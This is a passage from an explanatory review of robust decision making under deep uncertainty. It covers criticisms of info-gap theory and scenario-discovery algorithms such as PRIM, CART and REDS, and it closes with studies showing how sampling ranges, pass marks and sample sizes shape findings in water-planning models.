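A has the highest expected score when p is below 5/9, or about 56 percent, and B has the highest when p is above that. C, the winner under minimax regret, does not have the highest expected score at any value of p, so a Bayesian would call it a mistake. Someone who favors minimax regret could answer that they have a different aim, which is to limit how far the board can fall short of the best plan when it does not know p.

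The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad cite, accepts that the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities, but he still advises making the best guess one can and maximizing expected value. Following this advice, a board that put the chance of drought at 50 percent would choose A, expecting a score of 5.5. If the right figure were 90 percent, A's expected score would be 1.9, and B would have been far better.

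One reply to the Bayesian objection is to use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggested. The board might agree only that the chance of drought is between 10 and 50 percent. Plan A has the highest expected score throughout that range, so the board doesn't have to agree on an exact probability. If the range is 10 to 70 percent, the best plan depends on the probability, and the board needs another rule to choose between plans.

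Counting the distributions that favor each plan would provide one, but the same objection applies at a higher level. Savage argued that uncertainty about a probability reduces to an ordinary probability. A board member who thinks the chance of drought is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent is in effect putting it at 40 percent.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that one distribution in the set is correct and that the planner does not know which. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact figure, no distribution is uniquely correct, and giving the distributions weights is not the same as giving them probabilities. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, partly because RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. They also note that the reply does not help an analyst who counts futures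 directly, since exactly one future will happen. This is a serious problem for RDM because most studies count futures.

Another reply is to show which probabilities would change the choice and let the decision makers supply their own, as Robalino and Lempert did with their map of carrots and sticks. Here the board needs to know only that A is better when the chance of drought is below 56 percent. This removes the hidden weights, at least for drought. The approach gets harder with more uncertain inputs, because the analyst must choose which probabilities to show and how to weight everything else.

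RDM researchers can also reply that their method is not meant to pick a winner. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. On this view, the share of failing futures describes the model runs and does not measure how likely failure is. Mogensen and Thorstad respond that choosing which information any such tool should emphasize requires assuming something about what makes a decision good. A reader can also easily mistake "fails in 30 percent of futures" for "has a 30 percent chance of failing".

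Mogensen and Thorstad observe that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of plans chosen by robust satisficing, so the case for it as a rule of choice has to rest mainly on argument rather than experience.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

The criteria so far compare plans across a given collection of futures. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, works outward from a best guess instead. If U(h) is the set of all futures within distance h of the best guess, and r is the lowest acceptable result, then

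robustness of x = the largest h for which f(x, u) ≥ r for every future u in U(h)

The planner chooses the plan with the largest h. Which plan that is depends on r, as Ben-Haim (2012) argues in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, using the choice between a familiar technology and a promising but less certain one. Suppose an old treatment plant will score 5 if the best guess is right and loses half a point for each unit of error in that guess. A new design will score 8 if the guess is right but loses 2 points per unit. If the town needs a score of 3, the old plant can withstand 4 units of error and the new one only 2.5. If the town needs a 6, the old plant fails even when the guess is right, while the new design can withstand 1 unit. The new design is the more robust choice whenever the town needs more than 4. Ben-Haim concludes that there is no general answer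 to whether one should innovate, because the choice depends on what one needs.

Sniedovich has made two main criticisms of info-gap theory. The first is that it is not new, although Ben-Haim had called it radically different from earlier theories of decision. Sniedovich proved that it is a special case of Wald's maximin. The planner chooses a plan and a distance h, and the plan is judged by the worst future within that distance. The payoff is h if the plan still meets the requirement in that future and zero if it does not. The highest payoff the planner can guarantee equals the info-gap robustness. According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim argued that info-gap theory cannot be maximin because its model of uncertainty has no worst case. But the proof needs only a worst case within each distance h, and calculating info-gap robustness already involves finding one.

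The proof classifies the theory mathematically but does not show that it gives bad advice. Sniedovich's other criticism, which does bear on the advice, is that an info-gap analysis starts at the best guess and stops at the first failure, so it does not test futures farther away. Under deep uncertainty, the best guess may be poor and the range of possible futures enormous. *Risk Analysis 101* (2012) identifies info-gap's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", a concept from about 1960 for testing small disturbances around a known state.

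Suppose the best guess is that a river's flow will not change. Plan X works if the flow falls by up to 15 percent and fails beyond that. Plan Y brings in water from elsewhere once the flow has dropped by 10 percent, and it runs short only when the drop is between 8 and 10 percent. Info-gap theory ranks X higher because Y first fails at a smaller drop, 8 percent rather than 15. But if the flow could fall by up to 50 percent, X works over 30 percent of that range and Y over 96 percent. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 12* (2009) presents a similar case, in which the plan that info-gap theory ranks as more robust fails over most of the possible values.

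Info-gap theory is supposed to do without judgments about probability. A supporter could argue that Y's early failure matters more because small changes in flow are more likely than large ones, which may be true but relies on such a judgment. If the best guess comes from an opaque model, the water board also has no independent way to tell whether that guess is a sensible place to start.

McPhail and colleagues left info-gap theory out of their comparison because it examines only the area around an expected future. They also objected that it assumes all uncertain inputs move away from their expected values at the same rate. An analyst has to decide, for example, how many percentage points of population growth count as an error as large as one degree of warming.

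Ben-Haim's 2012 essay appeared in *Risk Analysis* directly after Sniedovich's *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), which repeats the criticism. Ben-Haim argues that planners have to act on the knowledge they have, even though it may be badly wrong, and that asking how much error a plan can tolerate balances knowledge against doubt. He adds that a plan chosen this way is often the one most likely to meet the requirement, even though choosing it requires no probabilities. As evidence, he cites formal results for a range of applications and signs that foraging animals and financial traders follow such strategies, which matter because competition would eliminate those that bet badly.

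This supports taking the method seriously when the best guess is reasonably good, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that the analysis misses futures far from that guess. Animals and traders make similar choices many times, in conditions that past results help them judge, while a city may build only one reservoir in a generation.

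## The statistics of finding the conditions for failure

A robustness criterion gives each plan a score, but planners who want to repair a plan also need to know which conditions make it fail. Analysts use scenario discovery to look for these conditions in the finished model runs. They usually choose the input values for the runs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and takes one value from each. They label each run a pass or a failure, and an algorithm searches for a region of the input space where failures cluster.

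The region is usually a box, defined by an upper or lower limit on each of a few inputs. With two inputs, the box is a rectangle on a graph. A box can be read as a failure scenario, such as "demand grows by more than a third and river flow falls by a tenth". The search needs only the table of inputs and labels. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) point out that the search works without using the model's internal workings, so it can be applied to any type of simulation.

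### Three aims in conflict

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, its density and how easily people can understand it. The first two have exact definitions:

coverage = failing runs inside the box ÷ all failing runs

density = failing runs inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Coverage and density are what machine learning researchers call recall and precision. A box around every run has perfect coverage but a density equal to only the overall failure rate, while a box around a single failing run has perfect density but is useless. Between these extremes, enlarging a box usually captures more failures but also includes more runs that pass.

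Interpretability has no agreed formula. Most analysts count the inputs that a box restricts, and also the boxes if there are several. Ter Horst and colleagues cite the scenario planner Schwartz's advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties. Counting inputs is a crude measure, since a board may find three familiar conditions easier to follow than one technical parameter.

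Bryant (2009) argued in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that no all-purpose formula can combine the three aims. Bryant wanted algorithms to produce a range of good compromises for people to choose from.

### How PRIM peels a box

The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 as a way to find regions of a data set with unusually high values. It works as follows:

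1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, try cutting off a thin slice at the low end of its range, then one at the high end. Each slice holds a fixed share of the runs in the box, typically 5 or 10 percent.
3. Make the one cut that leaves the highest density in the remaining box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the box holds only a minimum number of runs, such as 5 percent of the total.
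5. Try pasting slices back on, and keep any that do not lower the density.
6. Plot the coverage and density of every box along the way, and let a person choose one.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 runs of a water plan fail, and demand and river flow are the only inputs. Cutting the ten runs with the lowest demand removes no failures, so 20 of the remaining 90 runs fail and the density of failures rises from 20 to 22 percent. Cutting the ten runs with the highest flow removes one failure and leaves a density of 21 percent. The other two cuts, at high demand and low flow, remove many failures and lower the density. PRIM therefore cuts the low-demand slice and tries all four cuts again on the remaining 90 runs.

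PRIM is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does less damage. When each cut removes 10 percent of the remaining runs, PRIM needs about 22 cuts to shrink the box to a tenth of the original runs, while an algorithm that halves the data each time needs three or four.

Many studies skip pasting, and it seems to matter little. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019), it left average results across 33 test problems almost unchanged.

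A change to step 3 has mattered more. By default, the EMA Workbench, a free Python package, divides the gain in density by the amount of data a cut removes. This helps with inputs such as yes-or-no choices, where no cut can remove just 5 percent of the runs and the plain rule may favor a very large cut. According to ter Horst and colleagues, this is the only improvement to PRIM that has spread widely, because the most popular software uses it by default.

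PRIM's search still optimizes only density. A person considers coverage and interpretability at the end, when looking at the curve. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objected to this mismatch and proposed searching for good combinations of density, coverage and interpretability. The resulting boxes were only slightly better than those from careful use of PRIM.

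### An example with 882 runs

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* reanalyzes the data from the 2010 article in which Bryant and Lempert set out scenario discovery in full. Their model of a proposed US renewable energy standard had nine uncertain inputs, and 89 of its 882 runs counted as failures.

With slices of 10 percent, PRIM's last box restricts six inputs and contains 45 runs, all of which failed, but it misses the other 44 failures. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial moves back along the curve to a box with four restrictions and then drops one.

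| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density | Failures missed | Passing runs inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six restrictions | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 44 | 0 |
| Four restrictions | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 22 | 20 |
| Three restrictions | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 21 | 27 |

The three remaining conditions, in the model's own units, are:

- total biomass below about 756, in a range from 450 to 998
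- a demand elasticity between −0.42 and −0.20, in a range that starts at −0.80
- a backstop price for biomass above 150, in a range from 90 to 200

Biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and consumers cut back little when prices rise. At an elasticity of −0.42, a 10 percent price increase reduces demand by only about 4 percent.

### Checking that a condition is not a fluke

The tutorial dropped the restriction to a high cost for cellulosic fuel, which producers make from woody plants and crop waste. PRIM nearly always finds a cut that raises density, even on an input that has no effect, so Bryant and Lempert added two checks.

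One check gives each restriction a "quasi-p-value". Without the limit on cellulosic cost, the box holds 95 runs, of which 68 failed. With the limit, it holds 87 runs, of which 67 failed. If 87 runs were drawn at random from a population with the larger box's failure rate, at least 67 would be failures about 16 percent of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. For each of the other three restrictions, the quasi-p-value is less than 1 in 200,000.

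The term includes "quasi" because an ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the condition before seeing the data, but PRIM chose this one from up to 18 possible cuts because it raised the density. The calculation therefore understates how often luck produces such gains.

The other check is resampling, in which the software runs PRIM again on ten random subsamples of the data and records which inputs it restricts in boxes with similar coverage or density. PRIM restricted biomass, elasticity and backstop price in all ten runs, cellulosic cost in nine, and no other input in more than two.

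The two checks disagree about cellulosic cost. The subsamples all come from the same 882 runs, so a fluke in those runs can reappear in most of the subsamples, and nine out of ten is weaker support than it looks. Dropping the condition added eight runs to the box, only one of which failed, so it lowered the density slightly and made the box's description shorter.

### The failures left over

To look for a second failure scenario, PRIM sets aside the 95 runs in the first box and starts again on the other 787, which include 21 failures. In the tutorial, PRIM found no usable second box because the best candidate scored 0.35 and the software required at least 0.8.

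That result depends on the required score. The tutorial describes the rejected box's score of 0.35 as coverage, but the software's documentation defines the required score as a density, and the exact value matches a box of 48 runs with 17 failures. The rejected box would therefore have caught 17 of the 21 failures that the first box missed, with 35 percent of its runs failing, compared with under 3 percent of the 787 runs as a whole.

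Together the two boxes would have contained 85 of the 89 failures, though 58 of their 143 runs would have been passes. An agency that fears a missed failure far more than a false alarm might want the second box. That box might also be partly due to chance, because PRIM found it using only 21 failures.

### The same runs in a decision tree

The main alternative to PRIM is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). CART splits the runs into two groups at a threshold on one input, then splits each group again, and so on. It chooses each split to make the two new groups as uniform as possible. Gini impurity, the usual measure of how mixed a group is, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in the group that failed. It is zero if all the runs passed or all failed, and highest if half failed.

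CART divides the 882 runs into eight boxes. The best one restricts only demand elasticity and backstop price, and 54 of its 84 runs failed. Its coverage is 0.61 and its density is 0.64, both lower than for the three-condition PRIM box. Adding the next best box raises coverage to 0.83 but lowers density to 0.57.

The tree does not include total biomass, one of PRIM's three conditions, probably because a setting required every group to hold at least 44 runs, about 5 percent of the total. CART could not split a group of 84 into two groups of that size, so it had to stop before it could use biomass. Large splits use up the data quickly, a problem that PRIM avoids by removing thin slices.

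Unlike a PRIM box, the tree also describes the futures in which the plan succeeds, which is an advantage in a briefing. Three of its eight boxes, with 618 runs between them, contain no failures. In the largest of these, demand responds strongly to price and cellulosic yields are not at the very bottom of their range.

ter Horst and colleagues report that Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared the two algorithms in 2008. CART was fully automatic, but it tended to break a failure region into many small boxes that someone then had to piece together. Most later studies have used PRIM.

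### Putting the result into words

In the energy example, the plan passed in 27 of the 95 runs where biomass was scarce, the fallback supply was expensive and demand responded little to price. Of the 89 failures, 21 happened in other runs. If a briefing says only that the plan fails under those three conditions, a listener could reasonably conclude that it always fails under them and never fails otherwise.

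A more accurate version is: "In the model, the plan failed in about seven out of ten runs that met all three conditions, and in about one out of 37 runs that did not." The second half matters most to people who plan to use the failure scenario as a warning, because if they watch only biomass, price and demand, they will miss almost a quarter of the failures in the model.

Because the labels record only pass or fail, the 21 missed runs could be narrow failures or the worst failures in the ensemble. A briefing should describe the worst of them and anything it had in common with the others. It should also state whether the 27 passing runs passed comfortably or narrowly. If most passed narrowly, the three conditions are a better warning than a density of 0.72 suggests.

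The density is uncertain. If the 95 runs were a random sample from the box, the true failure rate there could plausibly lie anywhere from 62 to 81 percent. The reported figure is also probably too high, because PRIM chose the box to fit these particular runs. To correct for this, the water agency's engineers could run their simulation in a few hundred new futures inside and outside the box and count the failures.

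Like any count of futures, these percentages depend on the ranges that the analysts sampled and are not real-world probabilities.

### Slanted and curved regions

A box fits badly when the boundary between passing and failing is slanted. This is common, because many plans fail when one quantity exceeds another. Suppose a water plan fails whenever demand is greater than supply, and both can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal frequency. On a graph, the failures fill a triangle. A box with demand above 0.5 and supply below 0.5 contains only failures but misses half of them. Moving the limits to 0.25 and 0.75 raises coverage to 88 percent but lowers density to 78 percent. No box can contain all the failures and nothing else, although the condition "demand exceeds supply" describes them exactly.

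If analysts suspect such a relationship, they can give PRIM a new input, such as demand minus supply. Otherwise they need an algorithm that finds the relationship. In 2013, Dalal and colleagues proposed PCA-PRIM, which uses principal component analysis to rotate the whole input space before PRIM starts cutting. Each side of the box is then a limit on a weighted sum of the original inputs.

ter Horst (2025), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, explains the limits of this remedy. PCA-PRIM applies a single rotation everywhere, so it cannot follow a boundary that slants one way in one place and another way elsewhere. Dalal and colleagues themselves found that it did poorly on shapes such as rings and circles. The weighted sums are also hard to put into words, and Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied how people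 judge such scenarios.

Oblique decision trees, a newer option, work like CART but can make a slanted cut at each split, with a new angle every time. ter Horst tested six of these algorithms on artificial shapes and chose the best, HHCART(D), for further work. The 2026 article compares it with PRIM and CART on a rectangle turned by 45 degrees and a barbell made of two circles joined by a bar. The comparison uses 10,000 points for each shape, and both shapes have slightly blurred edges.

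| Algorithm | Rectangle: regions | Coverage / density (%) | Barbell: regions | Coverage / density (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 | 79 / 80 | 2 | 68 / 93 |
| CART | 3 | 70 / 86 | 4 | 77 / 90 |
| HHCART(D) | 2 | 80 / 84 | 1 | 88 / 79 |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. The numbers alone do not show this, since HHCART(D) beat PRIM on both measures for the rectangle. Their argument rests on interpretability. HHCART(D) needed two regions to describe one simple rectangle, and its single region for the barbell combined four slanted limits, each a weighted sum of the inputs. A rule of this kind might require that 0.6 times economic growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk, stay below 2.5. Few board members could judge whether that is likely.

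The test was small, with only two flat shapes, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand. But ter Horst had also tried the algorithms on a model of the European Union's energy transition, which has many more inputs. There, HHCART(D) produced long formulas that turned out on inspection to be limits on a single input, so it found nothing that a plain box would have missed.

Interacting inputs cause a different difficulty. PRIM evaluates one cut on one input at a time, so it can go wrong when two inputs matter only in combination. For example, a plan might fail when both inputs are high or both are low. Every thin slice of either input then has the same failure rate, which leaves no good basis for choosing the first cut. Later cuts may still find one of the two failure regions by chance, and a second search may find the other.

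### Failures that unfold differently

A pass mark can also group failures that have little in common. A reservoir that declines steadily for 30 years and one that swings between full and empty may both be below the minimum level in the final year. These failures probably have different causes and need different remedies, and a single box around both would describe neither well.

Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, proposed first using a clustering algorithm to group runs whose outputs follow similar curves over time. PRIM then searches for the inputs that lead to each group, treating membership in that group as the "failure".

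Steinmann tested this on models of an insect population and an oscillating chemical reaction, for which mathematicians can work out exactly where one kind of behavior changes to another. PRIM's boxes roughly matched those boundaries, even though the algorithm had no access to the equations. A third model, of shale gas, was too complex for anyone to derive the boundaries. PRIM still found conditions that predicted different patterns, but Steinmann had no known boundaries to check them against.

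*Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) extended the clustering method to several outcomes at once, using a model of a fictional protest movement that could turn violent. Clusters of outcomes over time are easier to turn into stories than a single value in a final year.

Steinmann's thesis argues that clustering takes subjective judgment out of the analysis. Clustering does remove the need for a pass mark, but someone must still choose how to measure the similarity of two curves and how many groups to form. Someone must also decide which patterns count as bad, since futures that are grouped together because they are similar may not be failures.

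### Finding the box with fewer runs

All of these methods need enough runs to fill the input space, which is a problem when a single run takes hours. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, use a rule of thumb for how thoroughly a sample covers the space:

J = n^(1/k)

where n is the number of runs and k the number of inputs. J is roughly the number of different levels of each input that the sample could test in every combination, and the suggested minimum is between 1.5 and 3. The 882 runs with nine inputs give a J of about 2.1. Keeping J at 2 with 30 inputs would take more than a billion runs. In practice, analysts rely on the fact that only a few inputs usually matter much.

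With too few runs, PRIM makes bad cuts because it cannot estimate failure rates accurately. If μ is the true failure rate in a slice that contains n runs, the estimate has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. Arzamasov gives an example with 400 runs and slices of 5 percent, so the first slice holds 20 runs. For a true rate of 8 percent, the typical error is about 6 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. Slices hold fewer runs as the box shrinks, so later estimates are worse.

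In another of Arzamasov's examples, failure depended on two of five inputs, and only nine of 100 runs were true failures. PRIM found both of those inputs but also put limits on two irrelevant ones, because nine points were too few to cover the irrelevant inputs' full ranges. A board that read this box would have worried about two conditions that had no effect on failure.

Arzamasov's remedy, later named REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios), puts a second model between the simulation and PRIM. The analyst first trains a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the available runs. The forest then predicts pass or fail for 100,000 new futures, which takes little time, and PRIM searches these predictions instead of the original runs. The forest makes some mistakes, but REDS does better than plain PRIM as long as those mistakes distort the estimated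 failure rate in a slice less than having too few runs would.

Arzamasov tested this on 32 mathematical functions and one simulation of an electricity grid, repeating each test 50 times. Arzamasov scored the boxes on a separate set of 10,000 points labeled by the true function or simulation. The table shows averages for the last, densest box each method found.

| Measure | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs | REDS, 400 runs |
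|---|---|---|---|
| Density (%) | 81 | 91 | 91 |
| Inputs restricted | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Irrelevant inputs restricted | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Overlap between boxes from different samples (%) | 43 | 47 | 53 |

REDS did about as well with 400 runs as PRIM did with 1,600, a reduction of 75 percent. The final version of the research, *REDS* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2021), reports an average reduction of 50 to 75 percent, depending on the measure of quality.

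The last row of the table shows that the boxes from both methods vary considerably between samples. It compares boxes that the same algorithm found in different samples from the same model, dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover. Even with REDS, this ratio is only a little over half. The densest boxes are probably less stable than those from the middle of the curve, which analysts more often choose. Still, the exact limits in a failure scenario, such as a backstop price of 150, deserve less trust than the list of inputs.

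Arzamasov and Böhm also found that REDS improves results when analysts have a finished table of runs but no access to the simulation. A public agency could be in that position if a contractor kept its model private. But a REDS box describes the random forest's predictions, so if the forest has missed a small pocket of failures, PRIM cannot find it among the 100,000 new points. Analysts should therefore use real runs of the simulation to calculate the coverage and density they report.

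Torres Lahoz and colleagues run more simulations during the search. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each result mainly from nearby runs, and use PRIM to find a box in its predictions. They then run the real simulation at new points inside the box or on its borders, add the results to the data and repeat. Each round improves the predictions around the current box, but the method may overlook a distant failure region that the initial sample missed.

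## Simulation tests: how far findings depend on the analyst's choices

Before an algorithm can search for failures, an analyst has to decide how far each input may vary, whether inputs move together, what counts as failure and how many futures to run. Any of these decisions can change the findings about the same plan.

Suppose plan P fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10 percent. Plan Q relies on a desalination plant, and it breaks its cost limit whenever rainfall rises by more than 5 percent, because the plant then stands idle. The analyst samples changes in rainfall evenly over one of three ranges:

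| Range sampled | Runs in which P fails | Runs in which Q fails |
|---|---|---|
| −20% to +20% | 25% | 37.5% |
| −20% to 0% | 50% | 0% |
| −8% to +20% | 0% | 54% |

P scores better than Q over the first range and worse over the second, but its failure scenario, "rainfall drops by more than 10 percent", is the same for both. The third range stops at −8 percent, so an analyst using it would see no failures and might tell the water board that P can cope with any change in rainfall.

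### Testing the claim of neutrality

Planners often call an analysis "scenario neutral" if it gives no future a higher probability than any other. In practice, they sample each input evenly across its range and independently of the others. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues (2020) tested whether such an analysis is in fact neutral.

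They studied hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin. Colorado allocates water by prior appropriation, under which older rights take priority over newer ones when the river runs low. The team assessed how vulnerable each user was to changes in the river's flow, and did so with four sets of futures:

- neutral samples centered on recent historical conditions
- futures based on climate projections
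- futures based on reconstructions of the climate before modern records
- neutral samples wide enough to span the other three sets

For each set, they used variance-based sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in a user's shortages among the inputs that cause it. A simple case shows why the ranges affect the answer. If a shortage is the sum of the effects of two independent inputs, each sampled evenly, the first input's share of the variance is

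(a₁w₁)² ÷ [(a₁w₁)² + (a₂w₂)²]

where w is the width of an input's range and a is the shortage that one unit of the input causes. If the two products are equal, each input accounts for half the variance. If the analyst doubles the first range, that input's share rises to 80 percent, although one unit of it does no more harm than before.

Quinn and colleagues found that the most important inputs and the ranking of users by robustness differed among the four sets. According to a summary in Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly. An agency that picks its signposts from one set of futures may therefore spend years watching a trend that ranks as minor in another, equally defensible set.

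Assuming that inputs are independent can also distort the results. If a plan fails only when demand is in the top tenth of its range and river flow is in the bottom tenth, independent sampling produces both conditions in 1 percent of runs. If hot, dry years reliably bring both together, the share could be as high as 10 percent. *Untangling Robust Decision Outcomes Given Correlations in Climatic and Economic Parameters* (2019) compares the inputs and thresholds found under different assumed correlations and reports that correlations can affect the results.

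The fourth set in the Colorado study covers everything in the other three, but it also reflects the analyst's choices, because it has its own ranges and gives the extremes as much weight as the middle. Reed, a member of the research team, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems. Reed suggests that analysts vary the design of the experiment as well as the inputs. The team recommends planning with several competing hypotheses about the future climate.

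The study is strong evidence that design choices are not automatically neutral, since one realistic case is enough to show the problem. It provides less evidence about how often changing the design would reverse a decision, because it ranked water users rather than plans.

### When the ranking of plans holds

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) ranked plans for the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town decides how much phosphorus pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Releasing less costs money, but too much phosphorus can push the lake past a tipping point. The model has five uncertain inputs: the average and variability of natural pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles pollution, and the discount rate for future economic benefits.

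An optimization program supplied 4,611 plans. The team tested them in 18,000 futures, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100, with the futures in each set following one of three patterns:

- clusters around four contrasting points, similar to studies that start from a few standard climate scenarios
- a line from the best conditions to the worst, with low supply paired with high demand, for example
- an even spread over the whole space

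A plan's robustness score often changed by more than 10 percent when the pattern changed. The line and the even spread, which both cover the full variety of outcomes, gave the most similar scores, while the clusters can miss some outcomes. Scores for economic benefit changed less than those for pollution, which rises sharply when the lake passes its tipping point.

Using a different set of futures changed many scores, but the scores usually moved together, so the plans mostly stayed in the same order. The number of futures also had little effect on the order. The test used 11 robustness criteria, including one that the team had left out of its 2018 comparison, the share of futures in which a plan performs acceptably.

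The exceptions were mainly criteria that measure the shape of a plan's results, such as how lopsided they are. Rankings by best-case reliability were also unstable, but only because so many plans tied. Almost every plan kept the lake clean all the time in some favorable future, so thousands scored 100 percent, and a plan that slipped to 99 percent could fall far down the list.

This result is only partly reassuring. McPhail and colleagues say it is probably specific to their case. They also drew all three patterns from the same ranges, so they did not test the choice that reversed the order of P and Q. As with the choice of criterion, two rankings can also agree on most plans but differ on which is best.

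Changing the range can reverse a ranking. McPhail and colleagues describe a study of airport planning by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, which compared a fixed plan with one that adapts to demand. The fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better over a wide one. A likely reason is that flexibility costs money and pays off only if demand differs greatly from what planners expect. Phadnis found a similar pattern among four ways for competing businesses to make decisions.

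An analyst can therefore make adaptive plans look better by choosing wide ranges. Researchers on deep uncertainty tend to recommend both wide ranges and adaptive plans, so a skeptic could suspect that the method assumes its conclusion. The researchers can answer that people usually set ranges too narrow, as the energy forecasters of the 1970s did. That argument is reasonable, but it is about the world, and the simulation runs cannot settle it.

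### How ranges change the failure scenario

Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, repeated a complete RDM analysis of a reservoir system in Ethiopia under four assumptions about its climatic and economic inputs. They sampled the inputs either evenly or from a bell curve, over either the original or extended ranges. They judged the alternatives by net present value and the share of farmers' water demand met.

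The extended ranges produced lower robustness scores, as expected if they include harsher conditions. More importantly, the assumptions could also change the conditions under which scenario discovery found that the most robust alternative fails.

This can happen even when the true boundary between success and failure does not change. Suppose a plan fails when the percentage growth in demand plus the percentage loss of river flow exceeds 50. If the analyst varies each from 0 to 30 percent, neither can cause failure alone. Every failure lies in the box where both exceed 20 percent, and half the runs in that box fail.

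Now suppose the analyst lets the loss of flow reach 60 percent. The single condition "river flow falls by more than 35 percent" then has 85 percent coverage and 85 percent density. For the same plan in the same model, an analyst using the first range would warn about demand and river flow together in a briefing, while one using the second could reasonably mention only river flow.

Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling evenly over extended ranges. The analyst is then less likely to stop short of a breaking point, as in the third row of the rainfall table. But the share of failures becomes an even poorer guide to how likely failure is, because more of the runs come from extreme conditions.

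### How many futures are enough

Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, kept the ranges and distributions nearly constant and varied only the number of futures. Bonham ranked 463 policies for reducing water deliveries from Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River, when its level is low. This ranking used 500 futures with different river flows, demands and starting reservoir levels. Bonham then drew smaller samples of 50 to 450 futures, 30 of each size, to see whether the ranking held.

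Bonham called a ranking accurate if its Kendall correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.975. This correlation is the share of policy pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Without ties, 0.975 means the rankings agree on almost 99 percent of pairs. The table shows how many futures it took for all, or all but one, of the 30 samples to reach that standard.

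| Outcome | Pass mark | Futures needed, ranking by share that pass | Futures needed, ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | under 10% | 250 | 400 |
| Longest run of years with reduced deliveries | under 10 years | 300 | 400 |
| Largest reduction in any year | under 1.375 million acre-feet | 50 | more than 450 |

Regret here means the 90th percentile of a policy's regret across futures. For the largest yearly reduction, the ranking of policies by this measure never settled, and even with 450 of the 500 futures, only about a quarter of the samples met the standard. The measure takes the worst year in each future and then nearly the worst future in the ensemble, so a few extreme runs can determine the ranking.

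The figure of 50 in the same row is less impressive than it looks, because many policies tie for first place. Each policy sets its own maximum reduction, and the many that cap it below the pass mark pass in every future by design. A small sample is enough to reproduce this ranking, but the ranking does not help anyone choose among the tied policies.

Bonham also looked for a way to judge a sample without running the model. One measure was the average length of a line in the shortest network connecting all the futures in a sample, which shows how thinly the sample covers the space. It explained 77 to 91 percent of the variation in accuracy for five of the six rankings, but only 27 percent for the unstable one.

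The test treats the ranking from all 500 futures as correct. A sample of 450 contains nine tenths of those futures, so the two rankings would tend to agree even if 500 were too few. The results show how many fewer futures an analyst could have run and still got a similar ranking, but not whether running thousands more would have changed it. They also apply only to rankings, and finding a failure scenario may need a different number of runs.

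### Moving the pass mark

The threshold an analyst sets for failure can affect the causes of failure as well as the number of failures. *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) reports on hundreds of thousands of simulated futures for the Upper Colorado, run with the state's water allocation model. As in the 2020 study by Hadjimichael and colleagues, the causes of shortages depended on the water user and on how severe a shortage had to be to count.

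A farm might suffer small shortages in any dry summer, for instance, but large ones only when a long drought coincides with growing demand from users with older water rights. A low threshold for failure would produce a scenario about summer rain, and a high one would produce a scenario about drought and demand. Both would be valid, but the farmer would need to prepare differently for each.

Averages over groups of users can hide these differences. Reed notes that neighboring farmers with similar rights sometimes face very different sources of stress, and that users with older rights are not always safer. A failure scenario defined for agriculture as a whole could therefore describe few individual farms.

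Hadjimichael responds by looking for scenario storylines, which describe how a particular course of events would affect many users. *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems* (Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to decade-long droughts and examines their effects on the basin's users and its obligations to downstream states. The framework lets analysts try different sets of impact measures and types of drought before selecting the storylines to present.

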